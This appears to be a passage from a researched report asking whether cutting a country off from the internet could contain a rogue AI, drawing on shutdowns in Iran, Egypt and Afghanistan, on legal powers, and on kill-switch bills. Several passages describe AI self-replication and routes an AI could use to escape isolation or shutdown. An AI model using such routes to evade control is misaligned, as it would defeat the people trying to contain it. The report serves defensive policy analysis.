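**Chinese computers abroad.** Chinese cloud companies also have servers outside the Firewall. Alibaba and Tencent were among the main hosts of the airport sales sites that Habib and colleagues found in Hong Kong. A Chinese company that rents machines on both sides of the border needs to move data and software between them, and an AI on the foreign machines could try to travel with them. Cutting the connections at the border would separate the two sides but leave the foreign machines running abroad, where officials in Beijing might find it harder to inspect them or switch them off.

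Chinese servers can get some protection by refusing connections from abroad, as government websites increasingly do. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) examines this practice. Such blocking stops simple attacks from foreign addresses, but an AI could get around it by renting or breaking into any computer in China and connecting from there.

China's own AI industry is probably the biggest weakness in the claim, because models that a rogue AI could be built on are already in the country. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests come from Alibaba, and their weights are on computers all over China. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July 2026 attack, is also Chinese. Such models would help defenders during a cut, but a rogue AI built on one of them would need to send in only a prompt and a few small programs. Even a dial-up line like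 those people used in Xinjiang could carry these within minutes.

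## What happened when Iran cut itself off during the 2026 war?

Xinjiang stayed connected to the rest of China during its ten-month shutdown, but Iran had no such support when it cut off the whole country in 2026. The shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel started bombing Iran, and lasted 87 days. Foreign traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its earlier level, while the domestic network largely kept working, at least in the first week. Officials, some businesses and owners of satellite terminals could still reach the internet abroad. The United States and Israel were also hacking Iranian systems, so the shutdown is the closest real test of whether isolation stops a capable attacker abroad, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether it did.

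### The National Information Network

Officials present the National Information Network (NIN), Iran's domestic network, as a project for cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, while Aceto and colleagues describe it as a central tool for managing unrest. Amir Rashidi, a digital-rights researcher whom Madory cites, argues that a domestic network makes a shutdown less damaging to the government that orders it, and so makes further shutdowns more likely.

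The NIN runs on private addresses, which are common in offices and homes. Unusually, Iran routed them between separate companies, much as one large office would route them between its departments. Private addresses keep out connections from abroad, but less reliably if a machine also has a public address or is directly connected to one that does.

The services on the network cover many everyday needs. During the war, Tasnim and other Iranian news agencies listed the services people could still use. *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), by Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that monitors Iran, summarises the list. It included search engines, maps, translators, video sites, government portals and four messaging apps. It also included sites for downloading phone software, which matter more the longer a cut lasts.

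Iran's foreign internet traffic passes through two gateways. The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and still serves mainly universities. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) came later and now carries nearly all the traffic. The two have separate equipment and did not always behave alike. On 9 January 2026, a day into that month's shutdown, universities behind IPM's gateway got their service back for several hours while most of the country stayed offline. According to reports that Aceto and colleagues cite, the government also controls all the major telecoms operators in some way, so few people who receive a shutdown order can refuse it.

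### How the method changed

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran relied heavily on withdrawing routes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka estimate that about 440 address blocks disappeared from the global routing table, 36 per cent of those previously visible. Most Iranians could still reach the country's domestic network, the NIN.

The government imposed a milder shutdown in 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in custody. It shut down the three main mobile networks from 4 p.m. until about midnight on 13 consecutive days, roughly 100 hours in all, according to Filterwatch's *IRAN* (2026). Fixed lines stayed on, which limited the economic damage, and traffic on them rose as some people switched from mobile.

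During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran left its internet routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateway. Aceto and colleagues report that the filters combined false DNS answers, a list of permitted protocols and deep packet inspection. Iran's domestic network, the NIN, stayed up, and so did "white" SIM cards, which give selected people unfiltered access. The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. Filterwatch says traffic fell by up to 97 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in other accounts, but millions of people kept some foreign access by using tools to get round censorship. IODA counts four days of shutdown, while Aceto and colleagues count about two weeks of disruption.

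### January 2026

The next shutdown began gradually. Protests over the economy broke out on 28 December 2025, and from the following day people in Tehran and several other cities reported local outages, slow connections and failing VPNs. Phones often appeared connected, but nothing would load. The authorities seem to have disrupted service at individual towers or provider sites, so the disruption didn't show up in most national statistics. Cloudflare's data did show a sharp fall in visits by people, with a low on 4 January, while the share from automated software rose. Part of the fall may reflect a public holiday on 2 January. But Aceto and colleagues also suggest that a bad connection makes people give up and hardly affects a program, which would limit the value of throttling against an AI.

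At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Within hours nearly all of them were gone. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1 per cent of the traffic into Iran by volume, though it accounted for about 12 per cent of web requests made by people in Cloudflare's data. TIC may have withdrawn the routes so that the authorities had only one address system to filter. The withdrawal gave anyone watching from abroad nearly five hours' warning of the shutdown.

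IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC (8 p.m. in Tehran) and had nearly stopped by 18:45. At 19:00, TIC also disconnected from some of its foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, but its remaining links kept nearly all the IPv4 routes active.

The authorities also lost or shut off much of what they had kept running in 2025. The NIN went down, along with white SIM cards, mobile phones and even landlines. Filterwatch says this was deliberate, while Project Ainita thought the shutdown looked rushed. Measurements from abroad cannot show which account is right. If the domestic failure was a mistake, Iran's government made it even though it had run three large shutdowns in a little over six years, and a government attempting its first could easily do worse.

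By 14 January the authorities had restored some telephone service and approved a list of domestic sites, including banks, shops and government-backed news outlets. Traffic to TIC's own network, which is normally light, also began to rise and fall slightly each day. Madory thinks this traffic probably belonged to approved users whose connections TIC was relaying.

Foreign traffic returned briefly several times before a fuller recovery began on 27 January, but even then it reached only about a quarter of its earlier level. According to Filterwatch, people could again use certain approved foreign services, including Google, Gmail, app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT. In tests that volunteers ran from inside Iran, WhatsApp generally worked before the shutdown but was completely blocked after it, which supports the claim that access had become more restrictive. So Iran already had a working whitelist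 when the war began a month later.

### The wartime cut

On 28 February, traffic dropped abruptly at 10:30 Tehran time, shortly after the first strikes. Three providers kept part of their traffic until about 12:50. Another, Mobinnet, lasted until 14:15 and for a while carried as much as 45 per cent of the few web requests still leaving the country. By around 15:30 the three largest operators had almost no traffic. The shutdown took about five hours, more than twice as long as in January, even though TIC already had the routine, the equipment and a whitelist in place.

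Cloudflare counts 87 days of shutdown, starting from the fall in traffic on 28 February. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86, because the daily scans they used show a partial loss on 28 February and a nearly complete one on 1 March, when 99 per cent of the Iranian machines on the scanning service's list had stopped responding.

As in January, the IPv4 routes mostly stayed up. About 3 per cent of the announced address space disappeared for 26 hours when the provider Respina took more than 20 smaller networks offline. On 1 March several networks lost the little traffic they had left at the same moment. Filterwatch suspects damage to fibre lines, power supplies or network hubs. The country was being bombed, so the government may not have caused every outage.

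The main difference from January was within Iran, where Filterwatch reports that the switch to the NIN was far smoother and domestic services had minimal disruption. Domestic text messages failed briefly but soon worked again. Delta Chat, a messaging app that people can run on their own servers, had an estimated one million active accounts in Iran, and its users could write to one another but not to anyone abroad. The authorities also prepared for television and telephones to fail. Channels close to the government told people to go to their local mosque or tune in to 95.5 FM for news if that happened.

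Other sources describe more disruption. The Jerusalem Post mentions reports that the national network (NIN) also failed on 28 February under the combined attack. *Iran war* (Kasraie, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW in the first week of March, reported that the blackout had severely curtailed communication within Iran as well as with the outside. Filterwatch itself mentions an outage that hit numerous domestic servers, including some of Delta Chat's. Filterwatch's account deserves more weight than the unattributed reports of a collapse because it draws on people who were running services inside the country. The NIN probably worked for most purposes, with interruptions. However, Filterwatch's evidence stops in early March, and outside monitors cannot see domestic traffic, so little is known about how well the network worked over the other 11 weeks.

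### Who stayed connected

In late March and early April, the scans that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka analysed found only 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, about 1 per cent of the usual number. Most of the machines that responded day after day were infrastructure. The largest group, about 2,500 machines, was in the core of the biggest mobile network. About 1,200 more belonged to HostIran, which rents out servers, and others were part of the state backbone and TIC's own gateway.

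The shutdown only partly cut off SabaIdea, which runs the popular video sites Aparat and Filimo. Ten of its 15 address blocks connected through TIC and became unreachable. The other five stayed reachable through a British content-delivery network, which announces the same addresses from many places worldwide. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka argue that TIC could not have blocked those addresses without disrupting the network's other customers. Servers abroad may have been answering, so the fact that the addresses were reachable does not show that traffic was entering Iran.

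Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced nearly all of the country's apparent reopening in April and May to the same false replies from the border that inflated the counts after each shutdown. The number of machines that scans could see rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May, but the share of address blocks that answered their own probes, which began in April, stayed at around 2 per cent.

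Scans provide little information about phones, which many people with privileged access used to get online. Holders of white SIM cards, newsrooms and some government systems kept their access. The fact-checking group Factnameh found that Telegram channels linked to the state and the Revolutionary Guards kept posting through both of the year's shutdowns, while independent and reformist outlets stopped.

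Access was also for sale. In the first days of the war, the mobile operator MCI offered unfiltered data packages that customers could buy by dialling a code. VPN developers found the codes while testing which parts of the network still worked. The government's scheme, "Pro Internet", was for businesses and began with 500 users. Applicants needed a special SIM card, an identity check and a business licence. A gigabyte of ordinary foreign traffic cost about $0.05, and a gigabyte from sites that Iran normally blocks cost $0.25. At the lower rate, a subscriber could have downloaded the 119-gigabyte weights of the larger Qwen model for about $6.

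The authorities relied on knowing who their users were. A trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, which began in January, required people to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address for their connection and promise in writing not to misuse it. People who connected to the international internet without approval got text messages from the police, warning that if they kept doing so they could lose their phone line and be taken to court. Such measures can deter people or help the police find them afterward, but they do little to stop a program that runs on an approved user's computer without the user's knowledge.

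### Starlink

Satellite terminals bypassed the gateway. Activists had been smuggling Starlink terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests, and thousands were in the country by 2026. After the January shutdown began, Starlink stopped charging users in Iran and reactivated suspended accounts, so the owner of an old terminal only had to switch it on.

Iran has been asking ITU since 2023 to have Starlink disabled within its borders. In November 2025, ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked Iran to do what it could to find and deactivate the terminals itself. The board also strongly urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration at ITU, to have the operator disable them immediately. The board has no power to enforce its decisions, and Starlink kept working. At home, Iran has passed a law that treats using Starlink as espionage, which can carry the death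 penalty.

The government also jammed Starlink's signal at times. Madory describes a new form of jamming in some cities in January, but in early March Filterwatch reported seeing no direct jamming of Starlink anywhere in Iran for two days. Interference with GPS, which the terminals use to find their position, continued across the country but had little effect on them. Supply was a bigger problem. Fewer terminals were getting across the border, and the price of some doubled to as much as $4,000.

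Owners made up for the shortage by sharing. Someone with a terminal could set up a VPN server at home and let friends and relatives connect to it over the domestic network (the NIN). Filterwatch estimates that this could multiply the number of people each terminal served by up to 20. In one month, more than 600 Starlink users downloaded one tool for doing this. Sharing this way requires a working NIN, so it would have been much harder to share a terminal beyond its own building in January, when the NIN was down. By keeping the NIN running, the government helped its own economy but also let a single terminal serve people across the country.

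On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026) collected the remark for *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* from posts on X, including some by Persian-language news outlets abroad, and found no other official who repeated it. The group thinks he mainly wanted to discourage people from buying Starlink terminals. Cutting the power would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and a terminal with a battery or generator might stay online anyway.

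### Bitcoin activity

A puzzling report suggests that more was getting out than the traffic figures imply. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) describes a measure of Bitcoin transactions that rose from roughly 20 per cent of its normal level near the start of the wartime cut to more than 75 per cent by the end. It later approached twice the normal level as restrictions eased in late May. Internet traffic had stayed below 1 per cent for most of the cut.

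EconoTimes does not name the study or the data provider behind these figures. Nor does it explain how anyone decided which transactions were Iranian, which matters because Bitcoin's public ledger does not record the country a payment came from. The initial fall is plausible, since the analytics company TRM Labs found that volumes on Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges dropped by about 80 per cent between 27 February and 1 March, according to Analytics Insight's *Iran Crypto Activity Plunges 80% Following US-Israel Strikes and Internet Shutdowns*. But TRM measured something different, and its figures do not cover the recovery.

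If the recovery was real, it would not have needed much bandwidth. A Bitcoin transaction is usually a few hundred bytes long, so an exchange with one approved connection could have sent thousands of them without visibly affecting national traffic. Customers could have placed their orders over the NIN. Some exchanges were also suspending withdrawals and processing transactions in batches, so the count may partly reflect how they dealt with a backlog. EconoTimes warns that the totals cannot show how many people were involved or whether ordinary households could reach their money, so the report is weak evidence about Iranians' access to Bitcoin.

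### The reopening

The cut ended on 26 May, when a vice-president announced that access was returning. Cloudflare saw traffic pick up from about 11:00 UTC and reach roughly 15 times the level of the previous week. Traffic peaked that day at only 40 per cent of its 2026 high. Tehran accounted for 91.6 per cent of web requests, and IPv6 stayed off. The share of address blocks that answered Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's probes rose from about 2 per cent to 10.5 per cent, while the routing tables hardly changed.

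The government said it had fully restored access. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, disputed this on 5 June in *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026). It reported that connections were very slow, many platforms and messaging apps were still blocked, and VPNs had stopped working or become too expensive. Iran had returned to heavy filtering, so some of the protection a cut might give, and some of the harm, continued after the cut officially ended.

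### Did cyberattacks on Iran continue?

The first wave of cyberattacks came as the bombing began. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command had taken part in operations that disrupted communications. American and Israeli media, as summarised by SecurityWeek, reported attempts to overload Iranian websites and "deep intrusions" into energy and aviation systems. Hackers put anti-government messages on the front page of IRNA, the state news agency. They also took over BadeSaba, a popular prayer app, and notified its users that help had arrived. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* links the app hack to Israel and says it was timed for the start of the air campaign.

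Attacks this closely coordinated with air strikes usually take weeks or months to prepare, so the intruders had probably gained access while Iran was connected to the global internet. The cut could not undo the intrusion, and it could have stopped the intruders from sending new commands or taking out more data only if they had no other way in.

Evidence from later in the shutdown is much weaker. A cybersecurity consultant in Dubai says in Khaleej Times' *Coordinated cyberattacks before US-Israel-Iran airstrikes expose global financial system* that someone hijacked Iranian state television on 1 March, the second day of the cut. If so, the attack happened while Iran was isolated, but it may not have come through the internet. Hackers had already broken into government satellite broadcasts in January, according to The Jerusalem Post, and a satellite signal does not pass through TIC's gateway.

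Atlas Magazine's *Major cyberattacks related to the Middle East conflict (February–March 2026)* (2026) goes further and lists the national outage itself as a cyberattack on the NIN. Attacks may have made the 87-day outage worse, but they are unlikely to have been its main cause. An overloaded network would not explain why selected users kept their access from the first hours, why the police threatened people who connected abroad, or why traffic began to recover on the day the government announced that access was returning.

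*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) argues that cyber operations have only a short time to make a significant difference once a war starts. The apparent lull after the first days fits that view, and Iran's isolation may have helped shorten that time. The lull could also have occurred because the attackers used up their prepared access on the first day and then relied on aircraft. Or there may have been no lull. Intelligence agencies do not disclose access they still have, Iran had good reason to hide successful attacks, and few people in the country could report what they saw. ACLED expected more information to emerge as people came back online.

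None of these accounts traces an intruder's commands across the closed border or shows an intruder losing control of a machine because of the cut. Either kind of evidence would be far more useful than a count of attacks.

### Attacks by Iranian groups

If cutting Iran off stopped remote attacks from abroad, it should also have made it harder for people inside Iran to attack targets abroad. Iran's own hackers offer a partial test of this.

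The shutdown may at first have held back cyberattacks by the Iranian state. On 4 March, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported in *Cyber Tensions Rise as Hacktivist Activity Surges Following Iran Strikes* (2026) that Iranian state units had not yet launched the large-scale retaliation many people expected. It said analysts attributed this to the internet disruption and to damage to Iran's command systems. Volunteer groups that supported Iran were already more active.

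The quiet had ended by 16 March, when The National (2026) reported that Iranian cyberattacks were proliferating, although Cloudflare still measured traffic from the country at close to zero. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented mass phishing campaigns, financial fraud and attacks that erased victims' data. Briefly's *Iran lashes out on the digital front as attacks go global* (2026) summarises Unit 42's findings, which include 149 attempts by a coalition of groups to knock 110 organisations offline. About 60 groups, some of them pro-Russian, were active in early March.

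Much of this activity came from outside Iran, so it could grow while the country was cut off. Sympathisers abroad could flood a website without any connection to Tehran. The leadership and other officials also kept their internet access, and a state hacking unit may well have had it too, so the attacks are not evidence that skilled people inside Iran were breaking through the filters. But they do show that isolating a country has little effect on attackers spread across several others, as copies of a rogue AI might be.

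### The banks after the border reopened

On 14 June 2026, 19 days after the cut ended, a cyberattack disrupted four major Iranian banks. Supermarkets could not take cards, petrol pumps could not take payment, and some shops wrote down purchases to settle later. Breached.Company (2026) reports that all four banks failed together because the attackers hit communications infrastructure they shared. A hacker group called Black Wolves claimed responsibility. A later attack hit state banks again but not private ones, according to Oman Observer's *Cyberattack hits state banks in Iran*.

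The timing is consistent with isolation having protected the banks, but does not prove it. This is only one sequence of events, and hackers had also hit Iran's central bank in 2022, when most fixed lines were open. The attackers could have broken in before the war and waited, entered during the cut through one of the approved connections, or had help from someone inside. Public reports do not include the date they first got into the shared system. Entry after 26 May would strengthen the case for isolation, but if they got in earlier, the cut failed either to keep them out or to remove them, and nobody found them during the 87 days offline.

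## Which other countries could cut themselves off, and who may order it?

Iran, Russia and China spent years building the means to control internet traffic at their borders. Many other governments shut down the internet with far less preparation, but usually only in one region, on mobile phones or for a single service. Few have tried to cut their international links while keeping a domestic network running. Whether a government could do so depends on how many links cross its border, who owns them and who has the legal power to close them.

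### What the yearly count includes

Access Now publishes the main yearly count of shutdowns. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. In 2016 the count covered only 28 countries, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64 came during protests or political instability, 12 around elections and 11 during school exams.

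Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India 65, together more than half of Access Now's total, and most of these affected a township or district. In Malkangiri district, in the Indian state of Odisha, the authorities suspended mobile and broadband service for nearly a week, according to the Internet Society's online tracker, *Internet Shutdowns*. Access Now also counts blocks on single services, such as Kenya's yearly block on Telegram during exams. The United States appears in the count for the first time, with one entry, but nobody there has tried to cut the country's internet connections to the rest of the world.

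A few governments have practice at cutting off a whole country. Iraq did it 36 times between May and September 2025 to stop cheating in exams, and cut off only its Kurdistan region another 16 times. Rosson and Anthonio count all of these as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. Exam cuts last a few hours, so they show that operators obey the order, but not that banks and hospitals could manage for a week without foreign links. Tanzania's government cut off the whole country for five days around its election in October 2025.

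Some countries can also lose their connection because of a decision made elsewhere. In 2025, 18 shutdowns came from outside the territory they affected. When Cameroon cut its internet, it also disrupted service in the Central African Republic, which gets some of its connectivity through Cameroon. A country that cut itself off to contain a rogue AI could disrupt a neighbour's service in the same way.

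### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt's government could quickly cut internet links at the border but had no domestic network to fall back on. Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, and organisers called a larger one for Friday the 28th. Providers withdrew most of the country's internet routes shortly after midnight that day, Cairo time.

The government had a legal basis for the order in Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law, which let the state take control of networks for national security. Vodafone, one of the mobile operators, said it had no legal or practical option but to comply. A more detailed timeline from Renesys showed the main providers going offline a few minutes apart, beginning with the state-controlled Telecom Egypt. James Cowie of Renesys thought this looked like the result of a series of phone calls rather than a single switch.

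Noor Data Networks, which served the stock exchange, stayed connected until 31 January. The mobile companies restored voice calls after about a day. Landlines kept working, so some people used old modems to dial internet providers in other countries.

Much of the domestic internet failed too, although nobody had ordered that. James Glanz and John Markoff of The New York Times reported in February 2011 that Egyptian networks had relied on systems abroad, including name servers, and that servers and cables inside the country were running but could carry very little traffic. The network was highly concentrated, which made the cut easy to carry out but its effects hard to limit. The reporters traced the weakness to one Cairo building, 26 Ramses Street, where most of the country's foreign links met, and to Telecom Egypt's control of the fibre that other providers leased.

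Service returned on the morning of 2 February, after about five and a half days. The government never fully explained why. The shutdown had failed in its main purpose, because the crowds kept growing and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated on 1 February. That night Mubarak announced that he would not stand for re-election. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at about $18 million a day, $90 million in all, excluding losses to businesses that merely depended on the internet. Foreign governments had also called for the connections to be restored. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures, but the timing suggests that the government ended the shutdown as part of a wider retreat. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

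In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two former ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds, then about $90 million, for the damage the cut had done to the economy. A higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

### Afghanistan, autumn 2025

The Taliban government began by restricting the internet in single provinces. On 16 September 2025, a spokesman for the governor of Balkh, in northern Afghanistan, said that the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had banned fibre-optic internet there to prevent immorality. He added that the authorities would build an alternative inside the country for essential needs. Other provinces had similar bans over the next two weeks, while mobile internet stayed on.

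On the afternoon of 29 September the whole country went offline in stages. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, measured connectivity at around 1 per cent of normal. An official told the news agency AFP that the shutdown would last until further notice and include thousands of telecoms towers. Phone calls also failed, because much of the telephone system used the same fibre.

The promised domestic alternative did not exist, so the result was a blackout. Airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, banks could not process transactions, and the United Nations mission fell back on radio and a few satellite links. Government offices lost their connections too.

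Service came back on 1 October, about 48 hours after the cut began. The BBC reported, citing a source close to the government, that the prime minister, Hassan Akhund, had ordered the restoration. Taliban officials had denied that there was any ban and said that old fibre-optic cables needed replacing. Repairs would not explain why every network in the country failed and recovered together, or why provincial officials had already announced bans. More likely, the leadership restored service because it found it could not run the country without the network. If so, one part of the government reversed another part's decision. The same could happen in a country that cut itself off because of an AI, because the ministers who ordered isolation might not be the ones who had to keep the airports open.

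### Counting the ways out of a country

In both countries, a state company controlled most of the fibre. Where many independent companies own links abroad, a government has to find all of these companies and make each one cut its links.

In November 2012, a day after Syria's internet went down during its civil war, Renesys published Cowie's post *Could It Happen In Your Country?*, which ranked countries by how many of their domestic providers had a direct connection to a foreign one.

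| Providers with foreign connections | Countries | Cowie's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Severe risk of disconnection |
| Fewer than 10 | 72 | Significant risk |
| 10 to 40 | 58 | Low risk |
| More than 40 | 32 | Resistant |

Cowie thought a determined government in the third group might manage a shutdown over days or weeks but would struggle to maintain it. In the fourth group, a government could impair service by closing the largest providers, but many paths would remain.

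The ranking is now 14 years old, and counting providers can mislead. Ten providers may all lease capacity in one cable, or one of the ten may carry nearly all the traffic. Later researchers therefore looked at the paths traffic takes. Leyba and colleagues, in *Borders and Gateways* (2019), used routing data to find the autonomous systems on each country's border and measure how much of its connectivity ran through a few of them.

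Gamero-Garrido and colleagues (2022) estimated how much of a country's incoming international traffic each autonomous system could observe or tamper with. They focused on countries that buy most of their connectivity from larger carriers. In 34 of these countries, a single autonomous system was in a position to handle traffic to more than 40 per cent of the country's internet addresses. That system often belonged to a submarine cable operator or a state-owned company, so in many of these countries the government already owns one of the main choke points.

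The United States would be one of the hardest countries to cut off. It has dozens of submarine cables, land links to Canada and Mexico, and many thousands of autonomous systems. Large technology companies own or lease much of the capacity across the Atlantic and use it to connect their data centres. An order that covered only internet providers would leave those private links open.

Britain is also in Cowie's most resistant group. About 60 submarine cables land there, and hundreds of networks exchange traffic in London. Being an island would make a cutoff a little easier, since there are few cable landing stations and officials know where they are. Germany has nine land neighbours and an exchange point in Frankfurt where more than 1,000 networks connect.

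A government in one of these countries could probably still stop most foreign traffic by ordering the largest carriers to block it, but finding the remaining links would take much longer. Researchers at RAND have considered control over large carriers as a response to a rogue AI. A country's place on the scale can also change. Russia still has thousands of operators, but it gained central control by making nearly all of them install its equipment.

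### Legal powers in the United States

The main American power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress extended to wired networks in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president may use it only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The president may then close any facility for wire communication, or have a government department take it over, if this is necessary for national security and defence. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war, and the government must compensate the owners of anything it takes over.

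The section requires a state or threat of war and a security need, which would make it awkward to apply to an AI that no foreign government controlled. A president could argue that an attack on American networks amounted to a threat of war, particularly before anybody knew who was behind it. If the country was already at war, the problem would mostly disappear, because the section doesn't require the enemy to have caused the security need.

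The rules for radio are broader. The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a "national emergency" of any kind, including a public disaster. Mobile networks and satellite terminals use radio, so in an emergency without a war, the president would have a clearer right to shut off mobile phones and Starlink than to close the cables that carry nearly all foreign traffic.

No president has used section 706 to close any part of the internet, so no court has decided how a law written for telephones and telegraphs applies to the internet. The government has had a procedure since 2006, called Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting off mobile service in an area if someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the government to keep most of the procedure's text secret.

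In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures, for 30 days at a time. Opponents called it an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president cruder and wider powers, which their bill would in practice have replaced with narrower ones.

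They tried again in February 2011, just after Egypt's shutdown, with a version that barred any official from shutting down the internet. Neither bill passed. In 2020 another group of lawmakers proposed repealing the emergency powers in section 706, and that failed too. The United States still has an old power that may be very broad, but nobody has prepared to use it.

### Powers in Britain and India

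British law fits an AI emergency better. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend or restrict a provider's service if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The threat can have any cause, so one from an AI would qualify. But Ofcom would have to direct each provider, and the section does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown.

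The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further by letting the government make temporary regulations with the force of an act of Parliament in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The definition of an emergency includes disruption to a communications system. The regulations expire after 30 days, or within seven days of going before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They would probably use section 132 first, since it needs no vote.

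India shows that a democracy can make shutdowns routine. Its rules let the most senior civil servant in the national or a state home ministry suspend telecoms services for up to 15 days at a time, and a committee then reviews the order. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish these orders and keep them proportionate. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the duty to publish makes India an exception among governments that shut down networks during protests. They found that officials publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025.

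International law does not forbid all shutdowns. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of access to information online where it violates human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). That leaves room for a cut that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A government facing a rogue AI would have a much stronger case than one trying to stop cheating in exams, provided it could show that the cut was likely to work and would end when the danger did.

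### The AI Kill Switch Act

The proposals of 2026 would give governments power over AI systems and data centres rather than over internet links at the border. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The day before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident was significant.

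The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model it has lost control of, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. Developers would have to keep a way to shut down their models in an imminent or catastrophic-risk event, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

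A law like this would have suited the Hugging Face incident. It would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer has nothing to switch off. DW also points out that the government would need the company concerned to cooperate.

That company may hesitate. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one would be easy to build, because shutting down a system loses them money and weakens their competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks the outcome depends on what companies have decided beforehand, since a switch is little use without a policy on when to press it. A legal order could overcome a company's reluctance, but officials would first have to learn of the incident.

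### Britain's refusal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an AI shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks would include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to national security or human life.

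Under the amendment, data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. They could reopen a data centre only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and operators could challenge enforcement action in the High Court.

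The amendment's definitions might not cover the AI that people fear most. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to operators of essential services. An AI that had secretly copied itself onto rented servers would not be offering a service to anyone. A court might interpret the definition broadly in an emergency, but a minister would not want to depend on that. The amendment also gives no power over cables or internet providers, so it would not cover an AI attacking Britain from abroad.

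Eleven MPs from several parties supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed it. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that a country isn't truly sovereign over AI if it cannot shut down a dangerous system on its own soil. The clause was before the House of Commons during the debate on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar last resort to stop a runaway system before it could damage national infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026).

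The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The refusal makes the proposal unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would offer little protection from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

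The government's objection is sound, but it applies better to cutting off access to foreign models or closing the border, either of which would leave the AI running in other countries. Sobel's clause was mainly about AI running in British data centres, where shutting down the hardware would stop that copy whatever happened abroad.

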